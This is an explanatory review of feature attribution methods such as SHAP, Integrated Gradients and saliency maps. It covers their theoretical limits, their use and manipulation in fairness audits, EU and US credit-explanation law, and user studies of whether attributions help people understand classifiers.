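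A non-zero score is more useful here. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP give a score of zero to any feature the model never uses, so an exact non-zero score proves that the output depends on the label somewhere. An engineer who raises the alarm at every non-zero score will never flag a network that ignores the label, but she may miss one that uses it. In the worst case her specificity is 1 and her sensitivity is 0, which again add up to 1. Even a non-zero score doesn't prove that the label matters near this particular X-ray. For example, in the function min(1, 2x), the feature x gets a score of 1 at x = 1, where the function is flat.

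Recourse is a change a person could make to get a better decision. Suppose a loan applicant has savings of £10,000, which the lender's model records as x = 1, and she needs an output of 1.05 for approval. If the model is f, she has to save another £500. If it is g, saving more would lower the output, and she would qualify by reducing her savings to about £9,440. Her savings get a score of 1 in both cases, so advice based on the score could be wrong about whether she should save more or less.

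### Running the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the end task precisely and then running the model on inputs relevant to that task. They find that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. Two runs, at x = 1 and x = 1.1, distinguish f from g. For a model with 20 features, 21 runs measure the effect of increasing each feature by a chosen step, whereas Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 feature sets to get stable KernelSHAP scores for a model of that size. The engineer can run the network with and without the scanner label, and the lender can run its model on changes the applicant could realistically make.

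With one feature, a complete score is the difference between two runs, f(1) − f(0). It fails in the example because the baseline of 0 is too far from the input. With a baseline of 0.9, f gets a score of 0.1 and g gets −0.08, so the signs match those of the slopes. An analyst can correct some attributions by choosing a baseline that fits the question, but the attribution then adds little information beyond the runs themselves.

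Running a model repeatedly also has limits. The outputs for two inputs do not determine the outputs for the inputs between them. If the output drops somewhere in a range of inputs, and the drop covers 5% of the range, 60 runs at random points in the range will miss it about 5% of the time. If the drop covers only a millionth of the range, it takes about three million runs to get the same chance of a miss. Testing every combination of feature values can take far more runs, since 20 features with five possible values each make about 95 trillion inputs. Changing one feature alone can also create an impossible case, as it can in marginal SHAP.

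The approach also requires an engineer to have some idea of what might be wrong with a network in order to choose which inputs to test. A map of scores may suggest some candidates. For example, few people would have thought to check whether the newsgroup classifier used the word "Posting". Once a map had suggested it, deleting the word and running the classifier again would have confirmed the fault.

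### Methods outside the theorem

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it correctly returns +1 for f and −1 for g. LIME's usual scores are not complete either. But a method that escapes the theorem may have a different weakness. Consider

k(x) = x − 0.001·sin(2000(x − 1))

which never differs from x by more than 0.001. Its slope at x = 1 is −1, yet raising x to 1.1 raises the output by about 0.1. The gradient is right about changes much smaller than a thousandth and wrong about any change that a person would notice.

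*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) generalises this point. It starts with the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. Learning the prediction for one input narrows the set, and learning the explanation may narrow it further. The paper calls an explanation informative if this further narrowing lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1. If the complexity stays the same, the explanation has not restricted what the model might do on other inputs.

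By this definition, an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still worthless, for example if it just repeats the prediction. Gradients of decision trees are nearly as uninformative. A tree's output is constant except at its decision boundaries, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A zero gradient rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at that input.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. Their proof changes a function only in a tiny region around the input, which gives its gradient the required value but leaves its outputs on a sample of other inputs unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues' examples instead keep the function's behaviour near the input and change it farther away. SHAP is also uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

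Gradients and SHAP both become informative when the user can rule out complicated functions. Gradients are informative for functions with small gradients and low curvature, and SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. But the definition of "informative" counts any reduction in complexity, however small, so a user may still learn very little from an informative explanation.

It is unclear how close trained networks are to the smooth functions for which gradients are informative. Training and architecture keep them from being arbitrary functions, but adversarial examples show that an ordinary image classifier's output can change sharply when its input changes very slightly. A classifier trained to resist such changes is probably closer to the smooth functions. A guarantee for an attribution therefore has to include a guarantee about the model.

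### Rankings that change with retraining

A different impossibility result concerns features that carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by importance across a whole dataset, measured for example by the average size of their SHAP values. They want a ranking to be faithful to the trained model, to stay the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed, and to order every pair of features. They call the last property completeness, but it is unrelated to scores adding up.

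The three requirements conflict when two equally accurate models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. This can happen when a model is retrained on data in which x₁ and x₂ are duplicates, because one model may use only x₁ and another only x₂. A faithful ranking changes with the model, so it is not stable. A stable ranking must either declare a tie or be wrong for one of the models.

Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting features as tied when the average does not separate them. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to learn about the data. It is less suitable for explaining a model already in use, because a customer refused by a bank needs to know about the model the bank used, not an average over others it could have trained.

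The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the survey of datasets matters more than the proof. The paper also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity. SHAP satisfies both, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is differentiable along the path and its gradient can be integrated, as Sarpong and Commey specify.

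### Minimal sufficient sets

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues criticise SHAP from formal logic. They use minimal sufficient sets, like those in Camburu's film-review example, but require a set to guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A set S is therefore sufficient for the prediction f(v) if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in S

A sufficient set of features is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

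The safe and the smoke alarm have the same Shapley values but different minimal sufficient sets. With both inputs on, the safe has one such set, containing both keys, and the alarm has two, each containing one detector. The researchers also define the reverse notion, a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Changing either key is enough for the safe, but the alarm stays on unless both detectors change.

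*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −½ when x₂ = 0 and 1½ when x₂ = 1, so x₂ affects the output only when x₁ = 0. The input to be explained is (1, 1), and all four combinations are equally likely in the background data.

| Features fixed at 1 | Expected output | Is an output of 1 guaranteed? |
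|---|---|---|
| None | ¾ | No |
| x₁ | 1 | Yes |
| x₂ | 1¼ | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

The only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The SHAP scores suggest the opposite, because x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores ¼. If x₁ comes first, it raises the expected output from ¾ to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the expected output from 1¼ to 1. These contributions of +¼ and −¼ average to 0. Feature x₂ contributes ½ when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to ¼.

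The choice of background data affects the scores here, but the choice between marginal and conditional distributions does not, because the features are independent. If the only background case is (0, 1), the scores are (−½, 0), so x₂ gets no credit. If it is (0, 0), the scores are (½, 1), and x₂ still ranks first. The conflict arises because the scores average effects in opposite directions, and because they measure changes in the expected output, while the lock's role is to keep the output constant.

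Huang and a co-author proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Boolean functions with misleading Shapley values exist for any number of features. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous function of two real-valued features, with a limit on how fast its output can change, that shows the same pattern as the lock and the dial. SHAP's failures are therefore not limited to functions with sudden jumps. These proofs establish that misleading cases exist, but not how often they arise in trained models.

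### Corrected scores

The proposed remedy keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the expected output with a v(S) that is 1 if the set S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. In the example, this changes the middle column of the table to 0, 1, 0 and 1. The corrected scores are (1, 0), which give all the credit to the lock. A feature's corrected score is provably 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on the numbers that a program assigns to classes, so they work for labels such as "cat" and "dog" without a probability.

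The corrected scores still lose some information. Every set except the empty one is sufficient for the alarm, while only the full set is sufficient for the safe. Both get corrected scores of (½, ½), so averaging over orders again hides the difference between "and" and "or", which was visible in the minimal sufficient sets. In the one-dimensional example, f and g both get a corrected score of 1. The corrected scores do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since they are not linear in the model's output, but they do not show which way the output would move.

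They also lose information about the size of each feature's effect. Consider 100x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), where each feature can be 0 or 1. Both features must be fixed to guarantee an output of exactly 101, so each gets a corrected score of ½, while SHAP with a baseline of zeros gives (100, 1). Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst set a tolerance within which two numerical outputs count as the same. Any tolerance below 1 leaves the corrected scores at ½ each, but at a tolerance of 1, fixing x₁ is sufficient and the scores become (1, 0), which makes x₂ irrelevant.

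Computing the scores is also difficult, because a program has to check guarantees that cover every possible input. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* identifies families of classifiers for which the calculation is tractable. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that many exact problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They add that such problems can still be manageable in practice, because solvers for one major class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

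For complex models, the program nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a finite sample of inputs, so its guarantee covers only that sample and can become trivial. For example, if no two past customers in the sample have exactly the same income, fixing the income leaves only one customer, so income alone counts as sufficient for any prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, using 50 predictions from each tabular dataset and 20 from MNIST. They ran nuSHAP on the same inputs that SHAP had sampled. They then scored the agreement between the two methods' top five features from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average score ranged from 0 on MNIST to 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods. That is too strong for the iris data, although some overlap is inevitable there because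 the dataset has only four features. On MNIST, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per prediction and SHAP took 281.

The low overlap shows that the two scores usually measure different things on these data. It doesn't show which score is better, because there was no independent standard of importance. The disagreement counts as an error in SHAP only if the user prefers logical relevance to changes in expected output as the measure of importance.

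### Is logical relevance the right standard?

Defenders of SHAP can object that the two methods measure different things and that neither refutes the other. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that it is hard to find a meaning for SHAP scores that would not mislead people. It cites an earlier justification of Shapley values, under which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0.

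Whether the dial's score of ¼ is wrong depends on what "influence" means. Once x₁ is fixed at 1, the dial has no influence on the output, and the score looks wrong. But the dial does affect the output when x₁ = 0, and SHAP averages over such cases by design. Shapley's condition guarantees a score of 0 only for a feature that adds nothing to any set, which is not true of the dial. It does not guarantee the converse, that a feature with a score of 0 has no influence, and the lock is a counterexample.

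Logical relevance suits a customer who wants to know which facts about her were enough for a refusal, so that she can check whether they are correct. A minimal sufficient set lists such facts. Logical relevance is less suited to showing how much each fact mattered, since a feature is either relevant or not. The guarantee that the set is sufficient also covers every combination of the other features, including impossible ones, unless the analyst excludes them. If a few altered pixels can fool an image classifier, a guarantee against all possible changes may require fixing most of the picture, and an explanation that lists most of the pixels is of little use.

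Others defend SHAP by its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one such defence, based on more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper and on discoveries in leading journals. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Citation counts are indeed no evidence that the scores were right. But the case for reassessment is strongest where researchers used the score itself as evidence. If they used SHAP only to choose what to investigate and then confirmed the result by experiment, the conclusion rests on the experiment, and a misleading score would mainly have wasted their time.

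## Can attributions be relied on in an audit?

An auditor can't rule out age discrimination in a lender's model by finding a low importance score for age. The model can treat young people badly without using age at all, so the score may be accurate but irrelevant. Scores can also change a great deal when the model's predictions barely change, so a low score may not even be a reliable sign that the model makes little use of age.

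### A correct score for an unfair model

*You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five people and a model that ignores whether they are young or mature. The table below presents it as a loan decision with invented numbers, where the model approves anyone who has spent at least five years in their current job.

| Applicant | Years in job | Would repay? | Decision |
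|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 12 | Yes | Approve |
| Mature | 8 | Yes | Approve |
| Mature | 3 | No | Refuse |
| Mature | 1 | No | Refuse |
| Young | 2 | Yes | Refuse |

The model's only mistake is to refuse a loan to the only young applicant, who deserves one. Both deserving mature applicants get loans, so the acceptance rate among deserving people is 100% for the mature group and 0% for the young group. This is the largest possible violation of equal opportunity, a criterion that compares these rates. Accuracy is also 100% for mature applicants and 0% for young ones. The overall approval rates are 50% and 0%, and that gap would approach 100 points if more deserving mature people applied.

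For the young applicant, marginal SHAP gives years in the job a score of −0.4 and age a score of 0. The score for age is correct because changing only someone's age would never change the decision. The example therefore shows that importance does not measure fairness, but not that the attribution is unfaithful to the model.

Conditional SHAP would give age and years in the job −0.2 each, because being young is enough to predict a refusal in this group. That might alert an auditor, but it does not measure fairness either. If the young applicant would have defaulted, the model would have made no mistakes, but both sets of scores would be unchanged. SHAP uses the model, the input and the background data, but not whether people repay, which is needed to calculate equal opportunity.

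A high score does not prove unfairness. If the lender required only two years in the job from young applicants, the model would be right about all five people, and the marginal SHAP score for age would rise from 0 to 0.5 for the young applicant. But some people define a fair process as one that ignores the sensitive feature. By that definition the original model is fair, and a score of zero for age is relevant evidence. An auditor therefore has to decide which definition of fairness to use before looking at any scores.

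### Fairness as a proxy for fidelity

Dimanov's thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning*, uses fairness "as a proxy measure for the fidelity" of an explanation method. This proxy fails in the example of the five applicants, where the explanation is faithful but the model is unfair. An unfaithful explanation could also accompany a fair model. The thesis's advice that regulators and auditors should not use importance scores to measure or enforce fairness is still sound, because it depends only on the weaker claim that importance scores don't always reflect whether a model is fair. To show that an explanation is unfaithful, one would have to show that the model uses a feature in a way that its score does not reflect.

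In a 2020 paper, Dimanov and colleagues altered trained networks so that a sensitive feature, such as gender or race, appeared much less important according to six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They did this for ten combinations of dataset and feature, using four datasets (income, bank marketing, German credit and COMPAS). In one set of networks trained on the income data, SHAP ranked gender among the top five features for an average of about 3,800 people before the alteration and for almost nobody afterward.

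Mean test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature, and 7.4% to 19.0% of test predictions changed. For gender in the income data, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and 10.3% of predictions changed. With only two possible predictions, about 6.5% of people must have gone from a correct prediction to a wrong one, and 3.8% the other way. The paper's phrase "little change in accuracy" reasonably describes the average but understates the effect on individuals. An auditor with both versions of a network could notice such changes, but auditors often see only the final version.

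The alterations made the sensitive feature look unimportant in every network, but they had no consistent effect on six measures of fairness. Some networks became less fair, some became fairer and others changed little. These results, which come from real data, support the point about the five applicants.

It is harder to say whether the new scores were unfaithful. The altered networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that the altered networks still used it. But the two sets of networks also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison is indirect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness, so some of the fall in their scores may be because the networks actually relied less on the feature. A more direct test would be to switch each person's recorded gender, leave everything else unchanged and count how many decisions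 change.

### Why scores can change when predictions barely do

In the earlier example of k(x), a tiny ripple reversed the slope while barely changing the output. A steeper ripple can also make the slope enormous. Adding 0.01·sin(10,000x) to f(x) = x moves the output by at most 0.01, but the slope becomes

1 + 100·cos(10,000x)

which ranges from −99 to 101. The slope is 101 at x = 0 and −99 at x ≈ 0.000314, although the outputs at those two points differ by only 0.000314. The gradient could therefore make the feature look about a hundred times as influential as it is.

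Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, trace the same problem in networks to curvature. The inputs near an image that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. The more sharply the surface curves, the more a small step along it can turn the gradient. For example, a step of 0.03 along a circle of radius 100 turns the perpendicular by about 0.02 degrees, while the same step along a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by about 172 degrees, nearly reversing it.

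Dombrowski and colleagues prove the general bound

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to a length of 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface near p, and d is the distance from p to q along the surface. That distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images may have very different gradients.

Many networks have sharp corners because they use ReLU units, which return 0 for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Replacing ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)), rounds off the corner at 0, and the curve is gentler when β is smaller. The limit on how fast the gradient can turn is proportional to β, but it also depends on the network's weights and may still be too high to be of practical use.

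Smoothing helps because the ripples rise and fall many times over a short distance, so their slopes mostly cancel. In the example, the average slope between x − w and x + w differs from 1 by at most 0.01/w. With w = 0.1, it must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. SmoothGrad approximates such an average by sampling, typically with 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input. That would be far too few here, since the slopes have a standard deviation of about 71 and the average of 50 random ones would have a standard error of 10. Dombrowski and colleagues instead replace ReLU with softplus when they calculate the explanation, and leave the model unchanged. This takes a single pass through the network. They prove that, for a network with one layer, it gives the same result as SmoothGrad with unlimited copies and a suitable kind of noise.

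Smoothed scores describe a smoothed version of the network, so they can be wrong about very small changes in the input. But an auditor usually wants to know how a noticeably higher income would affect a decision, and the smoothed score is better for that.

### Deliberate manipulation and defences

Dombrowski and colleagues made barely visible changes to photographs that caused the maps from six attribution methods to resemble an unrelated target, while the network's classifications stayed the same. In 2019, Dylan Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers on such attacks and ways to resist them.

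Several defences work to some extent. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, smoothing recovered the original maps, and the smoothed methods were substantially harder to manipulate directly. Baniecki and Biecek also describe training models to be more resistant, choosing the sampled data more carefully, and averaging explanations from several methods. Researchers still disagree about whether to repair the explanation methods or the models.

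Averaging across methods helps when someone has targeted only one of them. It would have done little in Dimanov and colleagues' experiments, where the sensitive feature lost importance under all six methods. No defence of this kind helps with the five loan applicants, because the score for age was already correct.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who provides the explanation and why. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. This is true of engineers debugging their own model, and largely true of a company and the doctors who use its software to detect skin cancer. A setting is adversarial if the parties' interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has little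 reason to give the customer an explanation that would help her contest the decision.

Bordt and colleagues argue that people want explanations mainly so they can trust a system or act, for example by contesting a decision or improving their chances next time. Both purposes require the explanation to be true. In a long relationship, a provider who gives false explanations risks losing trust, but a refused loan applicant may deal with the bank only once.

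A bank can choose among reasonable methods, settings, background data and models, and report the explanation that suits it, without tampering with anything. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. For German credit data, a single applicant had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations, and fewer than half of those that worked for one kind of model also worked for another. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) describes a similar effect without any conflict of interest, in which different ways of measuring distance between data points can lead to different explanations even when the models perform about equally well.

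A regulator could reduce the bank's discretion by prescribing the attribution method and the background data, but the bank would still choose the model. Several models may be about equally accurate, so an examiner would find it hard to argue that the bank had picked the wrong one.

This freedom can be useful in cooperative settings, where an engineer can try several explanations and learn from each. But Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the researchers behind the 2022 paper, is cautious about what anyone can guarantee even there. According to Jessica Hullman's account of a talk by von Luxburg, Shapley-based explanations provably recover a model's structure if they include interactions up to the highest order the model uses. The list of these interactions is short for a simple model but far too long to read for a deep network with many features.

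### Testing outcomes directly

An examiner must be able to run a model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with its decisions. Bordt and colleagues point out that, with this access, she can test the decisions directly on data she chooses. They conclude that explanations from the model's owner are then useless to her. If she wants an attribution to suggest what to test, she should calculate it herself instead of accepting the owner's.

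Changing each of the five applicants' ages and rerunning the model would show that it does not use age, but comparing its decisions for deserving young and mature applicants would reveal the 100-point gap.

Five people are too few to draw conclusions about a real model. With 1,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 50%, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 applicants in each group, the standard error is about 16 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

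Outcome tests have other limits. A lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, which makes equal opportunity hard to measure. Dimanov and colleagues note that a model usually cannot satisfy many fairness criteria at once, so the auditor has to decide which ones matter.

The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. European law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They must delete it afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. The article makes internal testing easier, but an outside auditor may need another source of data.

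### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask an organisation that used an AI system in a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions based on most of the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring.

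The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act appears to apply already, though this is not entirely clear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is not in that chapter, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the remaining provisions it did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender might argue that the right has no practical effect before December 2027.

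Importance scores could meet only part of a lender's duty to explain its decision. A list of the most influential features might help identify the main elements of the decision, if the lender also states what it compared the applicant with. The list would not show the system's role in the decision, such as whether an employee reviewed the output and could overrule it. It also would not show whether the model treats people like the applicant fairly.

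In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific principal reasons, usually in an adverse-action notice. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that, under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) circular on complex algorithms, lenders could not excuse a failure to comply by saying that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but lenders must still give reasons under the Act and Regulation B.

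A lender could use importance scores to select the reasons it gives for refusing an applicant, but the choice of baseline can change which reason comes first. Suppose a model's credit score is 2 × savings + years in job, with savings in tens of thousands of dollars. A refused applicant has savings of 1 and 2 years in the job, the average applicant has 1.5 and 5, and the average successful applicant has 4 and 6. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant scores 1 point lower for savings and 3 lower for years in job, so years in job comes first. Compared with the average successful applicant, the differences are 6 and 4, so savings comes first.

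| Comparison | Score for savings | Score for years in job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −1 | −3 | Too little time in job |
| Successful applicants | −6 | −4 | Too little saved |

Both calculations are correct, so a lender could choose whichever reason suited it without misreporting any score. A notice must also give the reason in words, since most applicants wouldn't understand a number such as −6.

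Federal lending law now gives less weight to outcome tests. From 1977, Regulation B contained an "effects test", which could make a practice unlawful for disadvantaging a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB removed the test in 2026, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes. The bureau says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not permit such tests, although a former CFPB official told Bloomberg Government, in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, that courts may well reject the change. On the bureau's reading, the unequal outcomes for the five applicants would not by themselves violate the Act, and an auditor would have to focus on whether the lender had used age.

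Lenders still have legal reasons to test outcomes. The effects-based theory remains part of many state laws, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) advises creditors not to scrap their testing programmes immediately, because applicants may still try to bring such claims themselves under the federal Act.

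## Do attributions help people understand a model?

Attributions help people with some tasks, such as noticing that a network relies on the background of a photograph. On other tasks, people do no better with attributions than without them, and sometimes do worse. How much attributions help depends on the question, the kind of data, how people read the scores, and how faithfully the scores reflect the network.

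Researchers often test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output for a new input, which is called forward simulation. Other experiments give people a practical task, such as catching a classifier's mistakes.

### Predicting a model's output

For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Most participants also saw one of six kinds of saliency map while studying. Nobody saw maps of the new images, because a map can give away the answer without teaching the viewer anything about the network.

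One comparison group saw no maps, and the other saw maps made without the network, which highlighted whatever stood out in the picture. The second group was a check on whether any map at all would make people pay more attention.

Each participant saw one of three scenarios, each with two possible answers. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests.

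| Scenario | No map | Map made without the network | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (plain gradient) |

In each of the first two scenarios, three methods gave a statistically significant improvement over no map, but only SmoothGrad did so in both. No method gave a significant improvement for the foxes. With about 30 people per group answering 21 questions each, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points there, but the groups using five of the six methods scored below the group with no map.

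Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps failed because they showed which parts of the image influenced the network but not what it detected there. Not knowing what was detected would matter less for the husky classifier, since anyone can see that a highlighted area is snow.

To test this idea, they measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike, and on the fox task the similarity was high for every method. This gives the idea some support, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. For example, a network that often confuses two species may not have a simple rule for people to learn.

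Attributions have a clearer benefit for tables with a few familiar features. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 335 people on data about wine, forests and incomes, with five features per case. One group saw no explanations, another saw importance scores without the negative values, and a third saw signed attributions from LIME or SHAP. In each of two sessions, participants trained on ten cases and then predicted the model's output for new ones. The two groups given explanations made 18 predictions with them and 18 without.

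People who had trained with either kind of explanation generally did better on the cases without explanations than people who had never seen one, so they had learned something lasting about the model. Signed attributions also helped when they were visible during the test, but this is weaker evidence of understanding, because participants could often get the answer by checking which label's bars added up to more.

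### Do more faithful attributions help more?

Higher fidelity does not seem to make attributions more useful to people. Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test, which measures fidelity. They found no positive relationship, and possibly a slightly negative one. In the husky and leaf scenarios, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores.

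A popular fidelity metric therefore predicted usefulness poorly, but fidelity may still matter, because the deletion score depends on how the tester removes pixels, and the six methods' maps differ in appearance as well as fidelity. Visually simpler maps, as measured by how well they compressed as JPEG files, were more useful for the huskies, but there was no clear pattern for the leaves.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided these problems by inventing both the model and its explanations. They showed 200 people a series of curves and told them an AI had sorted the curves into two classes. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random rises and falls of similar size. A heat map showed where to look, but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley.

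For one group, the highlighted region matched the feature's position. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then classified 20 more with heat maps but no feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
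| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Participants' accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than at 100% (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy barely changed between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a threshold below which further errors do not matter. But at 70% most people were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The experiment also had no group without heat maps, so it cannot show whether a misplaced map is worse than none.

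Large errors can therefore ruin an explanation, although the differences between real attribution methods may be smaller or of another kind. But fidelity alone was not enough. With correctly placed maps, only 23 of the 51 participants classified at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

People who use a classifier often have to decide whether to accept its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label. As in the previous experiment with photographs, one kind of heat map did not use the classifier and highlighted the most prominent object.

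| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (an attribution method) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heat map. On dog breeds, people who saw either Extremal Perturbation heat maps or similar images did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. Grad-CAM made little difference on either task.

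These figures come from a deliberately difficult mix of images. The classifier was right on only a third of them, and another third were adversarial images made to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would be right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds.

Heat maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match their frequency in ImageNet. The classifier alone, with a rule for rejecting labels with low confidence scores, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence score reached 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But the map made without the classifier also beat the classifier alone by several points, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object without explaining the classifier.

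Lay people did not get this benefit with ordinary dog photographs. Those who saw confidence scores, with or without heat maps, did worse than the classifier alone, which was right 81.1% of the time. A heat map often covers much of the dog's body without highlighting a feature that distinguishes its breed. Showing people similar training images raised accuracy to 82.9%, perhaps because they could compare the dogs directly. In a follow-up on ImageNet, six machine-learning researchers who saw similar images averaged 76.7% and five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps averaged 68.0%, but eleven people are too few to settle which is better for experts.

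In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, hiding the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

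The researchers call this confirmation bias, because people tended to believe a prediction once they had seen an explanation for it. However, the researchers compared the results with chance and not with a group that saw no explanations, so some participants may simply have been inclined to agree with whatever they saw.

In another task, people saw maps for four possible classes side by side and had to choose the right class. The maps helped only when the network had classified the bird correctly. In those cases, people using Grad-CAM chose the right class 71.2% of the time, compared with 26.4% when the network had made a mistake and 25% expected by chance.

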